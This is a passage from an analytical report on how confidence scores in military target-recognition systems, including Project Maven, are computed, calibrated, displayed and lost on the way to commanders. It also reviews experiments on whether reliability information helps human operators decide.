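Under this rule, an error of a pixel or two can make a detection of a small object count as wrong. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied people in infrared drone images, where the smallest are about 4 pixels wide and 12 high. At that size, a box of the right size that is two pixels off horizontally and one pixel off vertically has a ratio of only 0.30, and counts as wrong. The same error on a box of 32 by 96 pixels gives about 0.87. Of the detections in their data that failed the rule, 83.8% passed one based on the distance between the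 boxes and their difference in size.

The choice of rule affects the scores as well as the test results. When developers trained a detector to match its scores to the overlap rule, it learned to give low scores to people it had found. Zhang and Su used the distance rule in training instead, which improved calibration as measured by that rule, with almost no change in accuracy. An operator who sees 0.4 beside a tiny figure would need to know whether the score reflects doubt about the presence of a person or about the exact position of the box.

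Object size matters in ordinary photographs too. *Beyond Classification* (2023) found that modern detectors are miscalibrated unless developers correct them. On medium-sized objects, two of the detectors it tested, RetinaNet and FCOS, were equally accurate, but FCOS was better calibrated. A buyer comparing only accuracy figures would have missed this difference.

Bad weather can affect a detector's scores and its detections differently. In satellite images, *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that several existing methods tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which recalibration improved a detector's scores in fog, but its boxes still fit badly. It also describes a detector that was tested on driving images from an unfamiliar dataset, where its errors were mostly missed objects. A missed vehicle has no label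 or score, so an operator can't learn about it from the scores, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

### The same score where targets are rare

Scores can also lose their meaning when the mix of vehicles changes, even if the images are just as clear. Suppose a system correctly identifies 90% of troop transports and mislabels 2% of other vehicles as transports. Testers try it on 10,000 vehicles, of which 2,000 are transports. The system is then used on a civilian road where 50 in 10,000 vehicles are transports.

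| | Test | Civilian road |
|---|---|---|
| Real troop transports | 2,000 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Correct "troop transport" labels | 1,800 | 45 |
| False "troop transport" labels | 160 | 199 |
| Predictive value | 92% | 18% |
| Accuracy over all vehicles | 96% | 98% |

More than four in five of the labels on the road are false, although the system recognises each kind of vehicle exactly as well as before. Its accuracy has even gone up, because there are more cars and trucks and it is right about 98% of those. In general, with recall r, false alarm rate f and base rate b:

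predictive value = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose every "troop transport" label in the test had a score of 0.92. The score would be calibrated there, since 92% of the labels were right. On the road, the classifier would still give the same kind of picture a score of 0.92, because a picture of one vehicle doesn't show how many transports are in the area. But only 18% of the "troop transport" labels there would be right.

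Developers can adjust the score for a new base rate if the vehicles look the same in the test and on the road. They first convert the score to odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The odds that a randomly chosen vehicle is a transport are 2,000 to 8,000 in the test and 50 to 9,950 on the road. The odds on the road are about 50 times lower, so developers divide the score's odds by 50. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, which fall to about 2, or a 67% chance of being right. The label would need a score of about 0.998 to have a 90% chance of being right on the road.

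Temperature scaling can't make this adjustment, because with two classes it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. Here, 0.92 has to fall below 0.2. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies a scale and a shift to the scores of a classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals, whose raw scores were too close to 0 and 1. A shift like this can account for a new base rate.

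Nobody knows the base rate on a road in a war. If the road carried 20 transports instead of 50, the predictive value would be 8%, and with 200 it would be 48%. The base rate also depends on how the system chooses which vehicles to check. A drone that checks only vehicles reported by a reliable informant will encounter a higher share of transports than one that scans all the traffic on the same road.

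An operator who knows that transports are rare might discount the score. That is right only if the score is based on a mix of vehicles in which transports are more common. If developers have already adjusted the score for how rare transports are on the road, discounting it again could lead the operator to dismiss real ones. People often neglect base rates, but even an operator who considers them needs to know which mix of vehicles the score is based on.

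### Confidence stated in words

Users can ask a vision-language model how sure it is, and it will write a number. This stated confidence is part of the text the model generates and can differ from the internal probabilities it uses to choose its words.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to identify an object from four options. One model, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clear pictures, 74% at a visibility of 15.6 metres, and 25% at 1.95 metres, which is no better than guessing. At 1.95 metres, its stated confidence still averaged 0.90 and its internal confidence 0.81. When the researchers told it to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its stated confidence on a subset of the pictures averaged 0.96.

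The models' internal confidence scores were a good guide to accuracy in light fog but almost useless in the thickest fog. On the murkier images, three of the models were right only 45% to 50% of the time when their internal score was at least 0.9. Most of the models did say an image was too unclear when the researchers included that option, so the form of the question affected their answers.

These models are small enough to run on modest hardware, which may make them attractive for drones, but they are not the best available. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three leading models of the time and also found overconfidence in most experiments. The models' estimates got worse as image quality fell.

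Newer and larger models differ widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right on text questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than the guesser. The model with the most correct answers was not the best calibrated.

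In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on questions it got right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Calibration depends on the task as much as on the model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open mathematical conjectures to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model estimated its average chance of success at 62% and solved 10%, though it tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved. These results don't show how such models would judge a thermal image of a truck, so testers would have to measure that directly.

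Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy without making that confidence depend more on what the model saw. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to state one confidence for what they saw and another for their reasoning, so that users can find the source of the doubt. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested a model trained this way on mathematical problems with pictures. When they replaced its description of the picture with a different one, its confidence barely changed in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the same model without the extra training. A larger model with the same training had a fairly low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.081. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking what it saw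 in the picture.

### A poor view and an unfamiliar object

A low score can mean that the picture lacks the details that separate a bus from a carrier (aleatoric uncertainty). It can also mean that the classifier has never learned anything relevant to the object (epistemic uncertainty). *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) discusses both cases for military use.

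The operator's next step depends on why the system is uncertain. If the view is poor, the drone can fly closer or wait for the vehicle to turn. If the system was not trained on that type of vehicle, a sharper picture may only raise the score for the wrong label, and the operator needs a person or another source of information to identify the vehicle.

A single confidence score can't distinguish an ambiguous picture from an unfamiliar one. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, explain this by placing pictures in a space of features, as outlier detection does. One new picture might lie on the border between two classes, near many training examples of both, while another lies far from every example. A classifier could give each class 0.5 in both cases, even though it has plenty of evidence that the first picture is ambiguous and no evidence about the second.

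Their proposed remedy, evidential deep learning, replaces softmax. The network computes an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero but not negative. With K classes and evidence e₁ to e_K:

S = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K + K

belief in class i = eᵢ / S

uncertainty = K / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. For the picture on the border, the evidence might be 49 for each of two classes. S is then 100, each belief is 0.49 and the uncertainty is 0.02. For the picture far from everything, the evidence should be zero for both classes, so the beliefs are zero and the uncertainty is 1. Converting either result into ordinary probabilities gives 0.5 for each class, so the two pictures again look the same.

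The formula works only if the network computes little evidence for unfamiliar objects. Kaplan and colleagues report good results on standard tests, but recognising unfamiliar pictures remains difficult. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested ways to distinguish familiar images from darkened, blurred or otherwise altered ones. Three common measures that used only the model's predictions scored at most 0.543 on average, where 0.5 is chance. Measures from a separate model of the environment did much better. The study did not test evidential deep learning.

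The two kinds of uncertainty also overlap. Tomsett and colleagues count a noisy image as unfamiliar if it looks different from the training images, so fog could cause both kinds at once. A display that attributed the uncertainty to only one of them would sometimes be wrong.

Some errors may produce neither kind of uncertainty. Tomsett and colleagues give an example, which they admit is contrived, of a classifier that has learned to tell enemy vehicles apart by their camouflage. A vehicle with a new pattern should produce high epistemic uncertainty and alert the analyst. But if a vehicle has a pattern that the classifier associates with another type, the classifier may mislabel it with high confidence. The analyst notices this error only because the system also shows which part of the picture it relied on, and the analyst knows that the enemy uses several patterns on every type of vehicle.

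### Measures that include the rival labels

Developers of radar recognition faced this problem long before modern neural networks. *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, a 2003 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argued that every label an image analyst receives should come with an estimate of its reliability, and that researchers had generally overlooked this need. The proposed measure assesses the competing labels as well as the reported one. Sandia also showed that systems that seem similar can differ fundamentally in whether they can identify any targets with high confidence. This matters to a buyer because a system that finds many targets but never identifies one with high confidence may be of little use for decisions that require near certainty.

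Berenbeim, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Classification Decision Certainty and Doubt*, made a simpler proposal with support from the US Army and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. They compare the top score with each rival in turn:

certainty over rival i = top score − score of rival i

doubt about rival i = 1 / certainty over rival i

In the drone example, the classifier gives the vehicle 0.40 for "troop transport", 0.35 for "truck" and 0.25 for "bus". The certainty of "troop transport" over "truck" is 0.05, and the doubt is 20. Over "bus", the certainty is 0.15 and the doubt is about 6.7. Suppose another classifier also gives "troop transport" 0.40 but spreads the rest evenly over ten classes, at 0.06 each. The doubt is then only about 2.9 for each of those classes. Both classifiers have the same top score, but only the first gives another class a score nearly as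 high.

Separate figures for each rival label are also useful because some mistakes are much worse than others. Confusing a troop transport with an army truck might not change a commander's decision, but confusing it with a school bus should. Berenbeim and colleagues make the related point that even a small chance of a dangerous outcome can matter more than which label is most likely.

Their paper defines these measures but reports no tests of them. Because the doubt values are calculated from the classifier's scores, an overconfident classifier will also produce doubt values that are too low. The bus that scored 0.98 as a "carrier" has a doubt of about 1.03 for every rival class, close to the minimum of 1. There is no figure for "bus" because that classifier has no such class.

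## What do operators see of the system's uncertainty?

Scores and measures of doubt help an operator only if they reach the screen, and a designer can leave them out or reduce them to something simpler. In the drone example, the vehicle scored 0.40 as a troop transport, 0.35 as a truck and 0.25 as a bus. With a threshold of 0.3, a display could present it in any of these ways:

| Form | What the operator sees | What it keeps | What it discards |
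|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label or box | "Troop transport" | The top class | The score and the rival classes |
| Percentage | "Troop transport, 40%" | The top score | The rival classes |
| Word or colour band | "Troop transport, low confidence" | The rough level of the score | The rival classes and any differences within the band |
| Ranked list | "Troop transport 40%, truck 35%, bus 25%" | All three scores | Whether the evidence for all three was weak |
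| Detail on request | "Troop transport", with the scores in a pop-up | All three scores, for operators who open it | All three scores, for operators who don't |
| Alert | "Troop transport: check" | The fact that doubt passed a set limit | The amount of doubt, and any doubt below the limit |

A percentage looks precise even when the scores are not calibrated. IBM's *Confidence score*, a manual page for civilian image-inspection software, explains a score of 0.75 as 75% confidence that the software has identified the object correctly. Most readers will take this as a 75% chance.

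Bands are quicker to read but have arbitrary cutoffs. If "high confidence" starts at 0.8, a score of 0.81 gets the same label as 0.99 but a different one from 0.79. Alerts keep the screen uncluttered, but operators may take the absence of an alert as confirmation. An alert for low scores would not flag the bus that scored 0.98 as a "carrier".

### US Army designs

The Army has tried some of these forms in simulations of augmented reality, which overlays markings on a soldier's view of the scene. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), soldiers in virtual reality decided whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. The first display drew only a box around the figure. The second added a bar, filled in proportion to an estimate that ran from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy).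 The third showed the same estimate as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

The bar and dots show information that the plain box leaves out, but the team found little evidence that either changed the soldiers' overall error rate. Both displays can also mislead. The dots round to the nearest 10%, so an estimate of 96% fills all ten and looks like certainty. A half-full bar means that the software can't distinguish friend from enemy, but a soldier could take it for a moderate threat. The scale also has no position for a civilian. In the experiment, the software mistakenly drew boxes around some civilians, but those boxes had no bar or dots.

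Designers could instead show uncertainty through the appearance of the box itself. In earlier research that Gardony and colleagues cite, people rated fuzziness the most intuitive of six visual signs of uncertainty and transparency the least. But a fuzzy or faint box is harder to see, so a soldier might miss a target that needs a second look.

In a related problem in Somalia, Project Maven's developers had to choose whether to mark objects with an open box or a filled blob. Manson told Hendrix that a blob could hide details the operator needed to check, such as whether the object on a person's shoulder was a weapon.

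Rexwinkle, Moore and colleagues (2019), at the Army Research Laboratory, recommended that a target's highlight change gradually with the classification confidence instead of simply being on or off. They also wanted the highlighting to convey the target's class and priority, so a soldier who sees a strong highlight may not know whether it marks a near-certain identification or an urgent target.

Space is scarcer on a map, where each target is a small symbol among many. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways to show the uncertainty of target identities on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a military map application. The "label" design always showed the probabilities, while the "dot plus hover" design showed them only when the user moved the pointer over a dot. In a small trial with a simulated battle, users understood the situation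 better with the label design. Showing uncertainty would be harder on a map with hundreds of targets, because the labels would overlap and few operators would hover over every dot.

Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, lists five ways to show uncertainty on maps: such pop-ups, changes to colour or blur, added symbols, animation, and sound or vibration.

### How doubt disappears on the way to a commander

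A detection goes through several steps before anyone decides to fire, and the doubt about the vehicle the drone detected can shrink or disappear at each step. The figures here are again invented.

The software first compares each vehicle's confidence score with a threshold. If the display shows only labels, the analyst can't tell which vehicles above the threshold scored higher, and those below it aren't marked at all. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a vehicle that scores 0.28 as a troop transport gets no marking, so the analyst doesn't learn that the software found a possible transport there. The analyst may not even know what the threshold is.

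Tracking software then links detections across video frames so that the vehicle keeps one marking as it moves. This prevents the flicker that distracted Maven's early operators, but it also removes a rough sign that the software is not detecting the object reliably.

Tracking can also inflate the score. Suppose the vehicle gets the same three scores in 20 frames, and the tracker multiplies each class's scores together, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The new score for "troop transport" is:

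0.40²⁰ / (0.40²⁰ + 0.35²⁰ + 0.25²⁰) ≈ 0.94

This would be sound if the three classes were equally common and every frame provided independent evidence. But 20 frames cover less than a second of video and show almost the same picture, so the score has risen from 0.40 to 0.94 with almost no new information.

Data fusion merges the track with reports from other sensors. Suppose a radar detects a large vehicle in the same place, and the software combines the two reports into one symbol. The radar confirms that a vehicle is there, but not that it is a troop transport. Someone who learns that the symbol has two sources may think both identified the vehicle as a troop transport.

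In *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, published by Mobility Engineering Technology, Tarek Abdelzaher, the academic lead of an Army research alliance, compares AI systems that identify targets with old radar screens. Operators knew what a dot on the radar meant, but it is much harder to show them how an AI system gets from complex signals to "this is a target." According to the article, it is also not always clear how confident a fusion system is.

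Next, a person or a program copies the symbol to a target list. If the list has no field for confidence, the confidence figure isn't passed on. When the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine, it shared "points of interest" that often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location, according to Kraus. His account doesn't mention a confidence figure, though there may have been one.

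The commander hears only "troop transport, two sources, moving north", without the 0.25 for "bus" or the other two scores. The commander can ask the analyst how sure the identification is, but the analyst may have only the 0.94 to go on. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) reports that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from. Tracing it should be possible in principle. People had suggested to Manson that systems such as Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data. The tags would probably help an investigator after a strike more than a commander with minutes to decide.

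### What is public about Maven's screen

Public sources don't show whether users of the Maven Smart System see a confidence score. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed the system's developers and users and attended an exercise, but considered it inappropriate to publish details of a system in use.

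Official descriptions of the system are general. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over much of Project Maven in 2023, describes software that automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video and produces large volumes of detections. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency's director acknowledged that predicted threats need some corroboration before anyone briefs a senior commander or the president on them.

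*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a fuller account based on public demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents. According to the paper, computer vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the paper's evidence is about productivity and includes no figures for how often analysts catch a wrong label.

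Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next step at a Palantir event in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a third-party transcript with notes, records that he moved a detection into a targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". It then moved across a board with a column for each stage, and the software suggested which unit should attack. The notes list time to target, fuel and munitions among the criteria, and give one unit's time to target as 4 minutes 23 seconds, but don't mention a score for the identification. This is only weak evidence that users don't see one, because a short demonstration leaves out much of what is on a working screen.

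Probasco adds that the system can show different interfaces depending on the user's role or clearance, so an analyst and a commander may see different details. Soldiers noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm perform worse, and operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. These operators had some idea of how reliable the software was, but they may have got it by comparing its labels with the images.

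Screens may also get smaller. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports trials in which a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on. A phone has less room for a clear picture or a list of alternative labels.

The best-known account of someone using Maven comes from Manson. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, and could see little about why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and it is unclear from the published versions whether he ignored scores on the screen or had none to look at, or how many of the targets were correct.

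Manson also told Hendrix that the developers counted six points in their decision process where people were involved. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, according to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, although a commander still made the final decision to strike.

The number of targets has grown considerably, but the published figures count different things:

| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
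|---|---|---|
| Points of interest passed to Ukraine | 70 on some days, 267 on the busiest | Kraus |
| Targets Maven could process before it had language models | About 1,000 a day | GZERO Media |
| Targets Maven could process with language models | 5,000 a day | GZERO Media |
| Targets struck with Maven's help at the start of the 2026 Iran war | More than 1,000 in 24 hours | CSIS |
| Army goal for decisions to choose or dismiss a target | 1,000 an hour | Probasco |

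At 5,000 targets a day, one arrives every 17 seconds on average. If ten people were on duty at all times and shared the work equally, each would have just under three minutes per target. That is enough time to look at a picture and a score, but probably not to send another drone. The number of reviewers isn't public. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, up from more than 20,000 in May 2025, but many of them may never review a target. The estimate also relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

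### Summaries by language models

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision in Maven but don't find its targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told her that the models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. CSIS describes two examples that Palantir published in March 2026. In one, users could ask questions in ordinary language about detections from another company's software. In the other, an AI agent used detections from drones to recommend next steps. Both are Palantir's illustrations of what its product can do, not reports from the field.

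A fluent summary can hide the uncertainty in the labels behind it. Suppose the software labels twelve vehicles as troop transports, and a language model writes, "Twelve troop transports have moved north since dawn." If each label has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the expected number of real transports is between nine and ten, and the chance that all twelve are real is only 7%. The summary may also count a vehicle twice if the tracker lost it behind a building. If the model then adds, "The enemy is reinforcing the bridge," that sentence is a guess based on uncertain labels, but it sounds as certain as the count.

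Developers could also use a language model to report the classifier's uncertainty. They could give the model the scores along with the detections and instruct it to write "twelve possible troop transports, of which two or three are probably something else". The published examples don't show whether Maven's summaries include anything like this. An analyst could ask the assistant how sure it is, but the language model may generate a number unrelated to the classifier's scores for the vehicles.

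## Does telling operators about reliability help them decide?

In experiments, people usually respond to information about a machine's reliability, but their decisions don't always improve. They follow a label less often when its confidence score is low, but they often reject correct labels along with wrong ones. The information has helped most when it clearly separated correct labels from wrong ones, or when people were too busy to check every label.

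A more cautious operator isn't necessarily a better one. Suppose software has labelled a mixture of real transports and buses as "troop transport", and an analyst accepts the label for 90% of the transports and 30% of the buses. When the display warns of low confidence, the analyst accepts it for only 80% of the transports and 17% of the buses. This protects some buses and misses more transports, but the analyst is no better at telling the two apart. Researchers measure that ability as sensitivity, or d′:

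d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of transports for which the analyst accepts the label "transport", and the false alarm rate is the share of buses for which the analyst accepts it. The function z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. In this example d′ is about 1.8 with or without the warning, so the warning changed only the analyst's response bias, the general readiness to say "transport".

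### Ratings for expert analysts

Something similar happened when twelve expert analysts received confidence ratings in a University of Haifa experiment, *Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images*. They examined radar images in which recognition software had already marked possible targets. One type of marking was a plain ellipse around every target. The other two also showed whether the software's confidence was below 0.70, about 0.80 or over 0.90, one with a number and the other with one of three shapes.

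Hit rates, false alarm rates and d′ were similar for all three types. The plain ellipses produced slightly fewer false alarms, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The analysts did respond to the ratings, since their hits and false alarms both fell as the stated confidence fell.

The Haifa researchers argued that there were still good reasons to expect ratings to help in real work. With only twelve analysts, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The ratings may also have added little to what the analysts could see for themselves, if the images that were doubtful for the software also looked doubtful to an expert.

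Fletcher and colleagues (2017) got a similar result with simulated sonar. Rings on the display showed how likely each echo was to be a target, but they did not seem to help participants distinguish targets from noise.

### Aids for telling friends from enemies

Information about reliability did help in a series of Canadian experiments on a simpler aid for foot soldiers. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person ahead could be an enemy, a neutral or a friend without a working transponder.

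Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated a combat identification aid that was always right when it identified a friend but otherwise returned "unknown". They told half of the participants the predictive value of its response (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019, *Not all information is equal*). The other half had to judge the aid from experience. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves, but those who knew the true figure trusted and relied on it appropriately.

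To judge whether participants responded "appropriately", the researchers calculated how ready a person should be to shoot, given the share of enemies and the value of each outcome, and compared this with what participants did. For example, if 80% of people marked "unknown" are enemies, the odds are 4 to 1 that a given one is an enemy before the soldier looks more closely. At 60% the odds are only 1.5 to 1, so the soldier should require more visual evidence before firing. Someone who shoots equally readily in both cases is not using the information.

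A single reliability figure can correct a soldier's general readiness to shoot, but it can't show which of the people labeled "unknown" is a friend with a broken transponder, so the soldier still has to look for that.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then varied how the display showed the aid's reliability. They used either a pie chart or a mesh that broke up as reliability fell, and showed it with the aid's identification or separately. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better with the mesh, and relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and identification appeared together. Putting a confidence figure in a corner of the screen may therefore lose some of its benefit.

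An experiment by Walliser and colleagues (2016), which Du and colleagues also review, was closer to the use of target recognition on drones. Participants worked with four drones whose software identified targets as enemy or friendly. Those who knew how often the software was correct used a better strategy and performed better.

The Army's augmented reality experiment was less encouraging. A bar or a row of dots showed soldiers how likely a figure was to be an enemy. Gardony and colleagues recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed results from 29. The soldiers had to identify a figure by its camouflage as it walked towards them from 50 or 75 metres away. The researchers made some figures harder to identify by blending the friendly and enemy patterns. Soldiers were wrong 48% of the time when the blend was almost even, compared with 27% for figures in a pure pattern.

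The displays made little difference to errors overall, but the result for figures in a pure pattern depended on distance. The table shows the share of the soldiers' "enemy" decisions that were wrong:

| Display | Figure started at 50 metres | Figure started at 75 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 18% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 33% |

When soldiers had only the box, they were reluctant to call anyone an enemy, and they were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues think this caution came from training to avoid friendly fire. The caution disappeared for the more distant figures when the soldiers had an estimate from the software. The researchers concluded that soldiers trusted their own eyes when they could see well and the software when they could not.

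This would be a serious side effect in a system meant to prevent mistaken attacks, but the evidence is thin. The plausible ranges overlap, at 6% to 34% for the box and 20% to 47% for the dots. The range printed for the bar doesn't include the bar's estimate, which suggests a misprint. The team compared "enemy" with "friendly" decisions under each display but did not test the displays directly against one another.

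Speed may have contributed. The soldiers earned points in a game that encouraged quick decisions, and they decided in 3.3 seconds on average. A soldier who decided early relied on the software's estimate when it was least accurate.

### When a low score should change the answer

McGuirl and Sarter found in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006) that pilots were less likely to follow a neural network's wrong advice when they saw a graph of its confidence. The network advised them on how to handle ice forming on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only its overall reliability, while others saw the graph, which showed its current confidence and how that had changed over time. McGuirl and Sarter reasoned that an overall figure makes it hard to decide whether to follow the advice in a particular case.

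A later experiment with students found no such benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled its recommendations "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. These students did no better overall than the 64 who saw only the recommendations.

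Participants took the software's stated confidence into account. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones. They also took longer and found the work harder, yet their sensitivity (d′) was no higher than when the software was highly confident.

The paper's explanation for the difference is that the pilots' software was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% when it was low. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there are two possible answers, high and low confidence are equally common, and the person has no other information:

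| Advice right at high and low confidence | Always follow the advice | Reject it when confidence is low |
|---|---|---|
| 89% and 25%, as for the pilots | 57% right | 82% right |
| 90% and 60%, as for the students | 75% right | 65% right |

Low confidence gave the pilots a good reason to do the opposite of what the software advised, and some reported doing so. But they also rejected low-confidence advice that was correct. For the students, 60% was still better than a guess, so low confidence was a reason to check the recommendation rather than reject it. Knowing that confidence was low could help them only if checking revealed the error.

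Those calculations treat both kinds of error as equally bad, but they aren't when an operator is deciding whether to fire on a vehicle. If hitting a bus is 20 times as bad as letting a transport go, firing is justified only when the chance that the label is right exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. A score of 0.97 would then justify firing, but 0.60 and 0.90 would not. So an experiment that finds no benefit from distinguishing 60% from 90% doesn't show that scores are useless to an operator deciding whether to fire. To help with that decision, though, the scores would have to be accurate near the top of the scale.

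The 2024 experiment also tested whether it helps to show how the software reached its recommendation. The display listed the factors the software had used, such as rain on the route, and what it had calculated from them. With this display, the students made better use of the software, and did so faster. They improved by accepting more of its correct recommendations. An operator shown a mislabelled bus needs to reject the label, but the students rejected no more of the wrong recommendations, even though the display contained evidence of the software's mistakes.

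### Calibrated and overconfident scores

Few experiments directly compare good confidence scores with bad ones. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Meyers, Murry and colleagues asked 130 people online to check pictures that a classifier had labelled as cats or dogs. Participants had 15 seconds to check 15 pictures, about three of them mislabelled. A green border meant the classifier's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Participants started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for each picture that ended up with the wrong label.

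Some participants worked with an ordinary classifier that gave high confidence scores whether it was right or wrong. The others used a calibrated classifier, which developers had trained to give more realistic scores, partly by showing it pictures that belonged to neither class. Meyers and colleagues cite results from the wider project in which people performed better with the calibrated classifier, and from a related study in which they also decided faster.

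In their own paper, they analyse what participants wrote afterwards. Comments that the classifier was accurate when confident were at least four times as common among people with the calibrated version. One participant estimated that green labels were right about 95% of the time and yellow ones wrong about 95% of the time. A person who has one second per picture can use scores like that to concentrate on the pictures with yellow labels.

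Recognising a cat takes no special training, so these participants needed help only with where to look. An analyst with a blurred thermal image might look longer at a doubtful label and still be unable to correct it.

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of showing people well-calibrated uncertainty on harder questions. The team, from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, recruited 445 participants online to read descriptions of real people and predict, for example, whether a student would pass or fail. Participants received either no help, a model's prediction, or the prediction with a chart of its uncertainty. The model was right on 76% to 88% of the 50 cases selected for each type of question.

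Participants made more accurate decisions with the uncertainty chart than with the prediction alone, and their confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy more closely. A second experiment found similar benefits from several kinds of chart. This suggests the format matters less when the information is good, though the Canadian results show it can still matter.

The good calibration came from a method that an armed force could not use in the field. For each case, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies, ran the model on all of them, and used the spread of its scores as the measure of uncertainty. They then checked this measure against the correct answer before showing it to anyone, and they write that the approach would be "reckless and naive" without known answers. Their experiment is good evidence that people can use accurate uncertainty information, but not that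 a target recognition system can supply it.

### Which figure to give

Even a correct figure can be hard to use. Du, Huang and Yang gave university students different figures for the same detector and compared the results from 60 of them. In each 10-second trial, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, to simulate controlling a swarm of drones. They also had to report any person in four photographs from the drones. A detector raised an alert when it found someone, but the students had to leave the joystick task to check the photographs.

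Each student worked with a weaker and a stronger detector. The weaker one raised 24 alerts in 50 trials, 13 of them correct, and missed two people. One group learned the detector's predictive values, meaning that 54% of its alerts and 92% of its silences were correct. Another group learned that it was right in 74% of all trials. The last group learned that it detected 87% of the people present and stayed silent in 69% of the trials with no person present.

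| Figures the group received | Stayed on the joystick task when the detector was silent (weaker / stronger detector) | Total score per trial (weaker / stronger detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall success rate | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Detection and correct silence rates | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

Students who had the detection and correct silence rates scored significantly lower than both other groups. They could use these rates only by combining them with the base rate, which nobody had told them. A student who knew that silence was right 92% of the time could act on that figure directly.

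The higher scores came from the joystick task. The three groups were about equally accurate at detecting people and equally likely to check the photographs after an alert. Better figures therefore helped the students use their time well, but the experiment gives no reason to think they would catch more false labels. Every group received some figure, so the results don't show how the students would have done with none.

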